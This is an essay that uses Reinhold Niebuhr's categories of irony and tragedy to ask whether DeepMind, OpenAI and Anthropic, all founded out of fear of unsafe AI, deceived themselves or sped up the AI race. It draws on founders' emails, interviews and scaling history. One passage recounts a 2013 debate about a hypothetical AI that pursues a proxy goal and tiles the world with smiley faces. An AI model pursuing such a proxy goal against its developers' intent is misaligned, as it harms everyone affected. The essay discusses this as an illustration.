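# Pride, tragic choice or sound strategy: three readings of AI labs founded out of fear of unsafe AI

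## What the three readings claim

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. Each exists partly because people feared unsafe AI. Much of that fear concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The danger grows with capability, and a very capable system with the wrong aims might do irreversible damage. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next, stronger AI, adds to the fear. That process has begun. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in only four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

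People who feared a careless race to build AI founded all three labs, which now compete to build the strongest systems. The labs also arose partly in response to one another. According to the essay *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, OpenAI began as a counterweight to labs like DeepMind, and Anthropic as a counterweight to OpenAI.

The self-deception reading is that the founders were so confident in their own good intentions that they did not see what they were causing. The tragic reading, which is kinder, is that they saw the danger clearly and founded their labs anyway because competition had left them no clean option. The strategy reading is that they were simply right to take part, because doing so lowers total risk compared with staying out.

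The terms for the first two readings come from *The Irony of American History* (1952), by the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. Niebuhr was writing about the United States early in the Cold War, when it believed in its own innocence and had atomic bombs, and he wanted to know what kind of trouble it was in.

### Pathos, tragedy and irony

Niebuhr distinguished three kinds. Pathos is suffering that "elicits pity, but neither deserves admiration nor warrants contrition". It comes from accident and cross-purposes, and nobody is guilty of it. The clearest case is a natural disaster. Tragedy consists of "conscious choices of evil for the sake of good", and Niebuhr also included choices to sacrifice one high value for an equal or higher one. His example was threatening atomic destruction to keep the peace. Someone who makes such a choice is guilty but also deserves admiration.

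Irony involves a contrast that looks like chance, such as a strong nation that feels less safe than it did when it was weak. On a closer look, one side of the contrast turns out to have produced the other. Niebuhr's main example is virtue that "becomes vice through some hidden defect in the virtue". He added strength that turns into weakness through vanity, and wisdom that turns into folly because those who have it do not know its limits.

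The three differ most obviously in whether the actor knows about the harm. A tragic actor must know about it for the choice to be tragic, while an ironic actor does not, because the responsibility rests on "an unconscious weakness". In pathos, knowing hardly matters because it would have prevented nothing.

The categories also differ over whether the harm was necessary. In tragedy, the good cannot be achieved without the evil. Niebuhr cited the conflict between Antigone, who stands for the family's claims, and Creon, who stands for the state's. Each is right from their own standpoint, and Niebuhr thought it false to pretend that a prudent compromise is always available. In irony, the harm is avoidable. Niebuhr denied that destruction follows inevitably from human creativity, so an ironic actor could have achieved the good without the harm by recognizing a limit. An AI lab's situation is tragic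 if it had to build frontier models to have any influence, and ironic if it wrongly convinced itself that it had to.

In *Irony (fig.) and (lit.) in Modern American Religion*, Martin Marty (1984) quotes a definition of irony by the historian Gene Wise that is stricter than ordinary usage. The consequences of an act must be the opposite of what the actor intended, and "the fundamental cause of the disparity" must lie in the actor and his original purpose. Niebuhr applied the same requirement to the proverb that pride comes before the fall, saying that the fall is ironic only if pride helped to cause it.

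Much of what people call ironic about the labs does not yet meet this standard. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, the journalist Matthew d'Ancona (2026) contrasts the company's pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse with a trillion-dollar stock-market flotation and a pace of development that bring one closer. To call this contrast ironic in Niebuhr's sense, one would have to show that the founders' concern for safety, or the self-confidence that came with it, helped to produce the speed. If other companies would have developed AI just as fast without any worried founders, the contrast is odd and perhaps funny, but the founders' virtue did not cause it.

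Niebuhr used the atomic bomb to illustrate both tragedy and irony. The United States was in a tragic position because it had to threaten a terrible evil to prevent one, and in an ironic position because a nation that dreamed of pure virtue could now act responsibly only by risking guilt for that evil. The same history can therefore fit both categories. A lab could be tragic in its decision to compete and ironic in its belief that it was the right company to do so. A single verdict on all the labs will probably be too coarse, and even one lab may have to be judged decision by decision.

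### What awareness changes

For anyone looking for evidence, the most useful of Niebuhr's distinctions is whether a situation changes when the people in it come to understand it. Antigone still faces her dilemma after she understands it, and a refugee who sees that his situation is pitiful is still a refugee. But an ironic situation depends on people not seeing their own part in it, so when they do see it, Niebuhr wrote, the situation "must dissolve".

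The irony can end in two ways. The actor may give up the pretension, which Niebuhr called contrition, or cling to it harder, with a "desperate accentuation of the vanities", until irony turns into plain evil. His example of the second outcome was Soviet communism, which in his view stopped being ironic when it began presenting its tyranny as democracy and its imperialism as universal peace. The book's last chapter describes the second outcome a little differently, as a slide into despair or hatred of the accuser. This happens when a nation treats every charge against it as malice and never asks whether its confidence in its own justice contributed to the complaint.

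In his 1952 review in Partisan Review, the essayist Irving Kristol noted that of the three categories only irony "functions practically"; the other two are for contemplation. The choice of reading therefore has some practical consequences for the labs. If a lab has deceived itself, criticism might change what it does. If it faces a real tragic choice, criticism will at most make its leaders feel worse, and getting a different result requires changing the circumstances, for instance with rules that apply to all the competitors at once.

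The test is harder to apply than it sounds because it depends on what the actor becomes aware of. Niebuhr meant awareness of a "hidden vanity or pretension", not of danger. AI executives have been talking about danger for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He is plainly aware of the risk, but he could still be too confident, without realizing it, that he and his colleagues are the people who should handle it.

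In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) criticizes this second kind of blindness. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that the head of the company now winning the race, which is preparing to go public, is proposing how the industry should slow down. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Under Niebuhr's test, this is a better question than whether the warnings are sincere, because candid warnings count for little, and a company's giving up some claim to special trust would count for more.

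Writing fluently about humility also doesn't prove much. James K. A. Smith (2022), in *Reading The Irony of American History 70 years later*, points out that Niebuhr wrote of the justice Americans had established while Jim Crow segregation was still in force. Niebuhr wrote the standard account of this kind of blindness, yet he showed a good deal of it himself. Smith takes this as a reason to keep reading the book, which seems fair, but it is also a warning against treating a founder's essays about hubris as a cure for it.

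Contrition also does not require quitting. Niebuhr did not want the United States to give up its bombs. He criticized idealists who would renounce power to keep their souls pure, as well as people who insisted that any measure in a good cause must be virtuous. His model was Abraham Lincoln, who fought a war against slavery to the end and still refused to claim that God was simply on his side. An AI company could likewise recognize its own pretensions, repent of them, and keep building frontier models. From outside, it might look much like a company that had never recognized them. This is probably the test's biggest practical weakness, and it means the evidence has to come from what a company gives up when doing so hurts the company.

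Niebuhr thought that communities are worse than individuals at recognizing the irony in their own situation, because they have only "inchoate organs of self-criticism", but that a member of a group can sometimes see an irony in which the whole group is caught. Jacob Coxon may be an example. He quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) recounts that he left because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". When someone like that resigns, the company loses his insight and may be no more self-aware than before, and possibly less.

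### Where nothing has gone wrong, and where nobody was sincere

Pathos, tragedy and irony all presuppose that something bad has happened and needs explaining, which a defender of the strategy reading can deny. The fullest recent statement of that reading comes from the head of one of the labs, which is a reason to read it carefully but not to dismiss it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore looked for a middle way, in which it would build carefully, succeed commercially, and get AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this competition a "race to the top".

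This rests on a view of risk that Amodei sets out in his November essay. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, what safeguards they put on it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the chance is fixed. If he is right, a careful company at the frontier may lower the risk for everyone, and founding one may not be a wrong that needs explaining.

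Unlike the tragic reading, the strategic reading doesn't require the founders to admit to doing evil. But it does require that starting the lab worked, or was at least a good bet. Niebuhr defines tragedy by what the choice was *for*, so a tragic choice can fail completely and still be tragic. The strategic reading depends on what would have happened if the lab had stayed out, which the founders' sincerity can't establish.

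The strategy reading is harder to separate from the self-deception reading, because both are compatible with everything the founders have said. They differ on whether "better us than someone else" was true and on why the founders believed it. If it was false, and the founders believed it because it flattered them, then that belief is the hidden defect in their virtue, and they used the strategy to deceive themselves. But the belief may have been reasonable on the evidence of the time and still have turned out wrong, a possibility commentators tend to skip. That would be an honest mistake without vanity, and the closest of Niebuhr's categories would be pathos. Showing that the strategy failed would therefore not be enough to show that the founders deceived themselves.

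Amodei also changes his position in his September essay. He writes that he had recently become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and he calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Someone who favors the strategy reading will see this as a strategist updating on evidence, while a critic will see it as an admission that the race to the top did not restrain the race, and the text is consistent with both interpretations.

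The cynical reading differs from all of these in holding that the safety concern was never sincere. Alexander, who rejects it, lists its main versions: talk of extinction is hype to make the product seem capable enough for office work, a distraction from present harms, or, in the most popular version, a bid for regulatory capture, in which a few large companies get rules that shut out everyone else. Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues for something like the last version, accusing AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. The hype version appears in The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. The "also" in that title matters because a warning can help sales even when the speaker believes it.

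Alexander offers two main pieces of evidence against the cynics. First, people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Second, in October 2013 Amodei was already debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry.

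The survey shows that the worry is respectable, but not that a given executive holds it. The timing is much stronger evidence, and makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product. But it is evidence about where the concern came from, and a concern that was sincere in 2013 can become convenient by 2026. It also doesn't help us choose between self-deception, tragedy and strategy, since all three readings assume that the founders meant what they said.

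Cynics and ironists are easy to confuse because both criticize the labs, but only the cynics accuse them of knowingly deceiving people. Niebuhr thought that a purely hostile observer could never recognize irony, because that requires admitting that there was some virtue to go wrong. An overly sympathetic observer misses it too, by discounting the vanity. He also thought that unjust accusations make just ones harder to hear. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's advocacy has brought charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. If those charges are false, they may have made it easier for people at the company to dismiss criticism like Karpf's, which does not depend on them.

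The two views converge in one case. On Niebuhr's account, an actor who starts out sincere, learns of the pretension and then intensifies it ends up covering bad conduct with good words. A cynic would have predicted the same conduct from the start. Telling a company that began sincerely from one that never was sincere would require its earlier record, because the two would look the same in 2026.

The table compares the readings, with pathos for contrast.

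| Reading | Did the actors know? | Was the harm necessary? | Where is the fault? | What does awareness change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception (irony) | They did not see their own pretension | No | In a hidden weakness within their virtue | It ends the irony, through contrition or through hardening |
| Tragic choice | Yes | Yes, as the price of some good | In a deliberate choice, which also has something noble in it | Nothing; the dilemma remains |
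| Strategy | They knew the risks | Total risk falls, so there may be no net harm | Possibly nowhere | Nothing, unless the evidence turns against the strategy |
| Cynical | Yes, and they hid it | No | In greed or ambition | Nothing; they knew already |
| Pathos | It makes no difference | It served no purpose, and nobody chose it | Nowhere | Nothing |

### Whether history has a plot

All of this borrows from the theater, where a playwright arranges events so that the hero's flaw brings on the ending. Kristol (1952) objected that nobody arranged history. Calling a series of events tragic or ironic assumes that it has a meaningful plot, and without that assumption the events might just as well be senseless. Christians are committed to believing that history has meaning, but Kristol argued that Niebuhr's kind of Christian defers that meaning until the end of days, which may console a person but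 does not explain any particular event. He added that Niebuhr produced amiable platitudes when he discussed specific cases, and that Niebuhr's irony seemed always "on the verge of becoming his innocence".

Niebuhr anticipated some of this. His last chapter compares history to the inkblots of a Rorschach test, in which one patient sees a butterfly and another a frog, and he concedes that historical judgment is partly subjective. But he considers a pattern arbitrary if it distorts the facts, or if it rests on a coincidence so accidental that only "some special interest or passion" could make anyone think it significant. His example is a politician who compared the communist-ruled population of 1932 with the far larger one of 1950 and concluded that Roosevelt's New Deal had helped communism spread.

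Anyone who finds the labs' story obviously ironic may be making the same mistake as the politician in the example. Between 2010 and 2026, fear of unsafe AI spread from a few people to many, and a race that had hardly existed became intense. These two changes alone don't show that the fear produced the race. Showing that would require evidence of the steps in between, such as who founded which company in response to whom, and what money and talent followed.

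One may not need Niebuhr's religion to draw such patterns. He said that any fair observer can see some ironies, but that applying the category consistently depends on a governing faith. Many of his admirers accepted his account of irony without his theology. According to Scott Erwin, in *The Theological Vision of Reinhold Niebuhr’s The Irony of American History*, the philosopher Morton White saw that the two belonged together and rejected both. White asked why admitting history's ironic failures should commit anyone to obscure dogmas, and recommended reason and trial and error instead. Erwin is more sympathetic to Niebuhr, but thinks that *The Irony of American History* does not adequately explain why the irony would fail without the faith, although he finds the explanation in an earlier Niebuhr book convincing.

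This dispute matters less for the labs than it did for a nation. Kristol's objection is powerful against someone who finds a plot in the whole of American history, because that history had no single purpose for events to contradict. A company's founders wrote down what they intended, and its decisions leave a record, so one can ask whether a stated purpose led to the opposite result without holding any view about the meaning of history.

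The objection still applies to the ending, which a plot needs and this story does not yet have. Niebuhr doubted that Tolstoy could have written his ironic account of Napoleon's invasion of Russia while the invasion was going on. The catastrophe that the founders feared has not happened. If it never does, the strategy reading will look much better, though partly, perhaps, because of luck. For now, the outcome that critics can point to is the race itself, so the self-deception reading depends on whether the founders' fear helped to start that race or speed it up.

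## How fear of unsafe AI produced three competing labs

If fear helped start the race, it should show in what the founders wrote and said while they were starting their companies, before they had products to defend. A lawsuit has made much of that correspondence public for OpenAI. The evidence for DeepMind and Anthropic is thinner and consists mostly of interviews and other people's recollections.

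### DeepMind and its worried investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Few researchers expected AGI soon, but at the end of 2011 Legg repeated his forecast that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025. He also feared it. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he had urged people to prepare for superintelligent machines, and in a 2011 interview he named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

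Some of DeepMind's first money came from people who also worried about unsafe AI. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn both invested early, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists them among the key funders of AI safety work between 2000 and 2012. Elon Musk invested too, and said in 2014 that he had done it to keep an eye on AI, not for the return, though his money also helped pay for more AI development.

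Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to press reports, the founders insisted that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology, and Google agreed to keep it out of military use. Founders who cared only about the price would have had little reason to ask for either condition. But nobody has published the contract, so it is hard to say how much Google gave up or who could have enforced the terms. DeepMind's founders evidently thought that a giant company could own their work safely under the right conditions, a view that the people who started OpenAI in 2015 did not share.

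### "Someone other than Google"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, opens with a message Sam Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015, when Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Altman had concluded that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

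A month later Altman had a fuller plan. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest version of the future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. This left those decisions to five people, although the project was meant to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands. In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

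Musk has since told a jury that OpenAI exists because of a remark by Larry Page, Google's co-founder. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, recalled a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk had a stake in the case, since he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and ran a rival lab. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the suit to "sour grapes" after a lost power struggle. The verdict does not help settle the history, because the jury rejected Musk's claims without ruling on their merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

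Musk's messages from the time do support him about Google, though. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", meaning Hassabis's mind. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects more of these messages from the court exhibits. In 2018 Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk and kept him informed about OpenAI, wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could meaningfully do so.

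These messages mix the fear that nobody will be able to control a very powerful AI with the fear that the wrong person will control it. OpenAI's founders wrote about both, but in the early emails they wrote more about the second. In 2017, two of them described the company's goal as making the future good and avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". Founding another lab is a much better answer to the second fear, because a new competitor can weaken a monopoly but does not by itself make AI controllable. It makes AI harder to control if a race leaves less time for safety work.

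The launch statement had the same emphasis. Musk and Altman traded drafts of its opening paragraphs in December 2015. OpenAI would be a nonprofit, free of any obligation to generate financial returns, and would spread AI widely as an extension of individual human wills. Neither draft mentioned AI getting out of control, but the published announcement acknowledged further down how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly.

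### The distrust moves inside OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were using the argument they had made against Google against one another. They were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. On September 20 his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him and Altman. They said that all of them feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would imply "because it seemed so hubristic". Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and he left the board the next February.

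Dario Amodei was working at OpenAI that year, on a two-person safety team with Paul Christiano. Alexander quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei described trying to get AI organizations to cooperate. He feared an arms race in which companies would rush to develop the technology and neglect safety. Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley presented executives with a plan for a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body modeled on NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "How do we win?"

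On Alexander's account, incidents like this one set Amodei's safety faction against Brockman's business faction, and Brockman usually won. That may be a little unfair to Brockman. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety and refuse to destroy the world in a close race. The same email proposed custom AI hardware, a massive data center and a staff of about 900 by the end of 2020. As far as one can reconstruct it, Amodei's complaint was that OpenAI carried out the expansion in such plans but not the safety commitments.

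Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and founded Anthropic. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed that models would keep improving as developers put in more computing power, and that scaling them up was not enough without work on alignment. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft had driven them out. He said it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own. His account is milder than Alexander's, and he was a chief executive talking about a competitor he used to work for. In both accounts, he left because he did not trust OpenAI's leaders to handle what he expected them to build.

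Christiano left at about the same time and started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does not build frontier models. He had worked on the same tiny team as Amodei and was at least as worried; he later put the chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level at 50/50. This suggests that founding a competitor took both distrust of OpenAI and a belief that safety work had to be done inside a frontier lab run by one's own group.

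### The missing premise

Altman's first email contains most of the reasoning behind OpenAI, and the same reasoning would apply to Anthropic if another company's name replaced Google's. The reasoning is that AI is coming whatever anyone does, it matters who builds it first, and the company in the lead is the wrong one. Founding a lab on these grounds also requires believing that the new founders would be better, and the emails contain surprisingly little argument for that. On launch day Altman reported that the team was joking about DeepMind's rival job offers, which "unfortunately" lacked "do the right thing" on their side. Musk told the staff that they were outgunned by a ridiculous margin but "we have right on our side".

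DeepMind only partly fits this pattern. When it started, there was no leading AGI company to distrust, and its founders' wariness shows mainly in the terms they sought from Google.

The case against DeepMind was also thin. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis there, called most of what the emails say about it "absolute rubbish". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to do good, and that Musk and OpenAI's leaders had abused DeepMind's openness in letting them into its labs. De Freitas was defending his old employer, but in the published emails Musk never explains where he got the idea that Hassabis wanted one mind to rule the world. When readers of *OpenAI Email Archives* tried to work out why the founders feared Hassabis in particular, they suggested Google's ownership of DeepMind and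 his skill at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

The founders may have had better reasons that they discussed only in person, but anyone who distrusts the newest lab can use the same argument to justify the next one. Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, while accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission.

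Other responses to the same fear were available. Hedley wanted a coalition, and Zilis wanted to slow the leader down. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is withheld in the published emails warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Musk and his colleagues understood the objection to openness, but nobody in the exchange considered whether the lab itself might add to the danger.

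### Was the fear real?

This account has so far assumed that the founders sincerely feared unsafe AI, which cynics deny. Alexander says AI company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, but the 2013 debate he cites for Amodei supports this less fully than he suggests.

Five people took part. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working to make future AI safe. Holden Karnofsky ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. Amodei takes the more relaxed side in every disagreement where MIRI's summary (2014) names him.

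Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it ignores people and tiles the world with smiley faces. In the full transcript, also from MIRI (2014), Amodei objected that such an AI would need a detailed model of what makes humans smile, so it would be very strange for its programmers to give it such a brittle goal. He suggested that the AIs that work at all may also tend to be safe, in which case many potentially world-ending systems would fail before they could do harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can work without being safe, although it can't be safe without working. Amodei also expected that people would be able to inspect the inner workings of a question-answering AI, and he called transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. He and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky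 thought it was hard.

Amodei took the problem seriously and agreed that making a general AI behave predictably would be far harder than building a Mars rover. But he was one of the skeptics in the room, and his warnings then were not the ones he gives now. The 2017 podcast is better evidence for Alexander's claim, because by then Amodei, as an ordinary employee, was describing the race he still warns about. His alarm did grow along with his stake in the industry, as a cynic could point out, but AI also improved enormously in those years, and much of that growth in alarm came before he had a company of his own.

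For OpenAI, the private emails are better evidence than any public statement, because the writers did not expect the public to read them. But one important reader was Musk, a likely funder who was known to fear AI, so anyone who wanted his money had a strong incentive to express the same fear. Altman, however, had already written on his blog in February 2015, three months before he proposed the lab, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

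The emails also contain the cynics' best evidence. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". Altman planned to hold back a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way. Sutskever defended sharing research partly "for recruitment purposes", and Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". In the September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. PC Gamer also quotes an undated note from the court files whose author wants to "get there first" and reflects that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad". The magazine attributes the note to Altman and guesses that it dates from 2016 to 2018, but neither is certain, so it is weak evidence about any one person.

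Most of this shows people making use of a belief that they may also have sincerely held. Brockman followed his remark about the moral high ground with a list of things OpenAI would have to do to keep it, including more safety work. The admission about money is poor evidence of cynicism, because people who had never cared about the mission would probably not have reproached themselves for losing sight of it. Openness is a more awkward case, because the private reason, recruitment, was less noble than the public one. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for Wired that candidly said OpenAI might stop sharing research if it became dangerous, but he did not mention recruitment.

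Alexander also points to people who lost something by warning about AI or gained nothing from it. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, only Yann LeCun says he isn't worried, and he is the one who runs a $3 billion AI company. If talk of doom were mainly a sales technique, one would expect him to use it. None of these people founded the three labs, so their behavior, like the survey of researchers, is only indirect evidence about the founders.

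David Krueger, an AI researcher who was in the field before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, comes close to the most plausible view. In testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded at openparliament.ca, he called the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate stunt "demonstrably false". He also granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. He thought they were building something that scared them because of the money, the belief that somebody else would do it anyway, and, for some, a wish to see AI replace humanity. All of these motives are compatible with sincere fear.

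The claim that the concern about unsafe AI was never sincere is therefore wrong about Amodei and looks weak for the founders of OpenAI. The best evidence that the concern was sincere at DeepMind is Legg's thesis, which came two years before the company was founded.

The choice between the readings also depends on what else the founders sincerely believed. Niebuhr's irony requires sincere confidence in one's own virtue, and OpenAI's launch-day messages are full of it. A tragic choice requires a sense that founding another competitor might itself do harm, but the 2015 emails show little sense of this. Altman presented the new lab as simply a good idea, given that AI was coming anyway. Amodei, by contrast, had warned publicly about an arms race in 2017, so he must have known the danger when he helped start another competitor in 2021. There is therefore more evidence for the tragic and strategy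 readings in his case.

In 2013 Amodei questioned Yudkowsky's belief that he could make progress on AI safety where academics could not. The reasoning looked circular to Amodei because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from a small field that Yudkowsky had largely defined himself, so Amodei asked for an example from any other field. Anthropic's founders relied on a similar belief about themselves when they left OpenAI, and they should be asked the same question.

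## Whether the labs sped up the race they feared

Whether a lab's actions made the race faster or fiercer depends on what would have happened if the lab had not existed or had acted differently.

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed from 2020 without OpenAI, so the best available evidence is what rivals already had, what they did next, and what their executives have admitted since. Bringing a capability forward by some months is also different from changing who holds it. Someone who mainly fears a monopoly, as OpenAI's founders seem to have done in 2015, might count the latter as a success even if AI arrives a year sooner.

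In 2025 a critic from within the AI safety community argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists". An accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The critic granted that Amodei and his colleagues had real safety concerns and had tried to delay some releases. But he objected that they had scaled up OpenAI's language models at great speed and then founded a company that competed with OpenAI on capabilities. He thought each of these actions had shortened the time left for safety work so much that nothing else they did could make up for it. He also admitted that his essay was not a balanced analysis, and much of his case concerns what happened at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

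### Scaling and GPT-3

Modern language models rest on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI found out what happens when transformers get much bigger. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on scaling laws. These describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. By the paper's figures, ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%, if data and computing power kept up. A company could now estimate how much lower a bigger model's error would be before building it, which made it much easier to justify spending a fortune on one.

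The journalist Karen Hao, a critic of Amodei, reports in her book on OpenAI that he had safety reasons for scaling. He wanted a model good enough at language for people to discuss human values with it and correct it. He also argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. By her account, he hoped that a lead would give his team time to make the most capable models safe. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, when researchers still considered an experiment with a few dozen chips large. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up step by step. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

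Scaling also brought in money for more scaling. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. He cared little about its game-playing AI or its robot hand, and wanted something that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for a $1 billion deal to go through.

The lead did not work as Amodei had hoped. OpenAI published its methods, and in June 2020 it opened GPT-3 to outside developers, apparently against his wishes. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. DeepMind put more resources into language models. It had recently hired Geoffrey Irving, who brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for scale. Meta's leaders turned down their researchers' request for similar resources. Hao concludes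 that until ChatGPT, no other company, including Google, was willing to spend without limit on scaling. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion without saying exactly what the product would look like.

Brin (2025) supports part of this. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, the Google co-founder told a Stanford audience that the company "messed up" after publishing the transformer paper because it did not take the idea seriously enough or invest in scaling up its computing power.

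The critic goes too far in saying that only Amodei and his collaborators were massively scaling transformers. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that error falls predictably with more data, in language and other tasks. Google published an 11-billion-parameter transformer in October 2019 and Microsoft published one with 17 billion in February 2020, when OpenAI's largest published model still had 1.5 billion. Google also published PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against the idea that Google's leaders held back from giant models until ChatGPT frightened them.

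This evidence is also limited, because the Google and Microsoft models came after GPT-2 and Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner. Only Baidu's result is independent of OpenAI's influence. Models seem likely to have grown anyway, but probably not tenfold in one step in 2020. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 brought very large models forward by a year or two. The exact figure is uncertain, but there was probably some effect, and concern for safety was among its causes.

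### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of an AI's outputs and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the AI to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including DeepMind's co-founder Legg, published the method in 2017. They used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, and in their experiments people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

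Researchers at the labs developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety research. Christiano regarded it as a basic solution that researchers had to build before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI whose work people cannot judge. But RLHF also makes a model follow instructions and avoid offending customers, and a company that wants to sell a chatbot needs both. Of everything the labs did, developing RLHF comes closest to Niebuhr's idea of a virtue with a hidden defect, if it did speed up the race.

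In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the claim that the technique was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient interface and to the public not having noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

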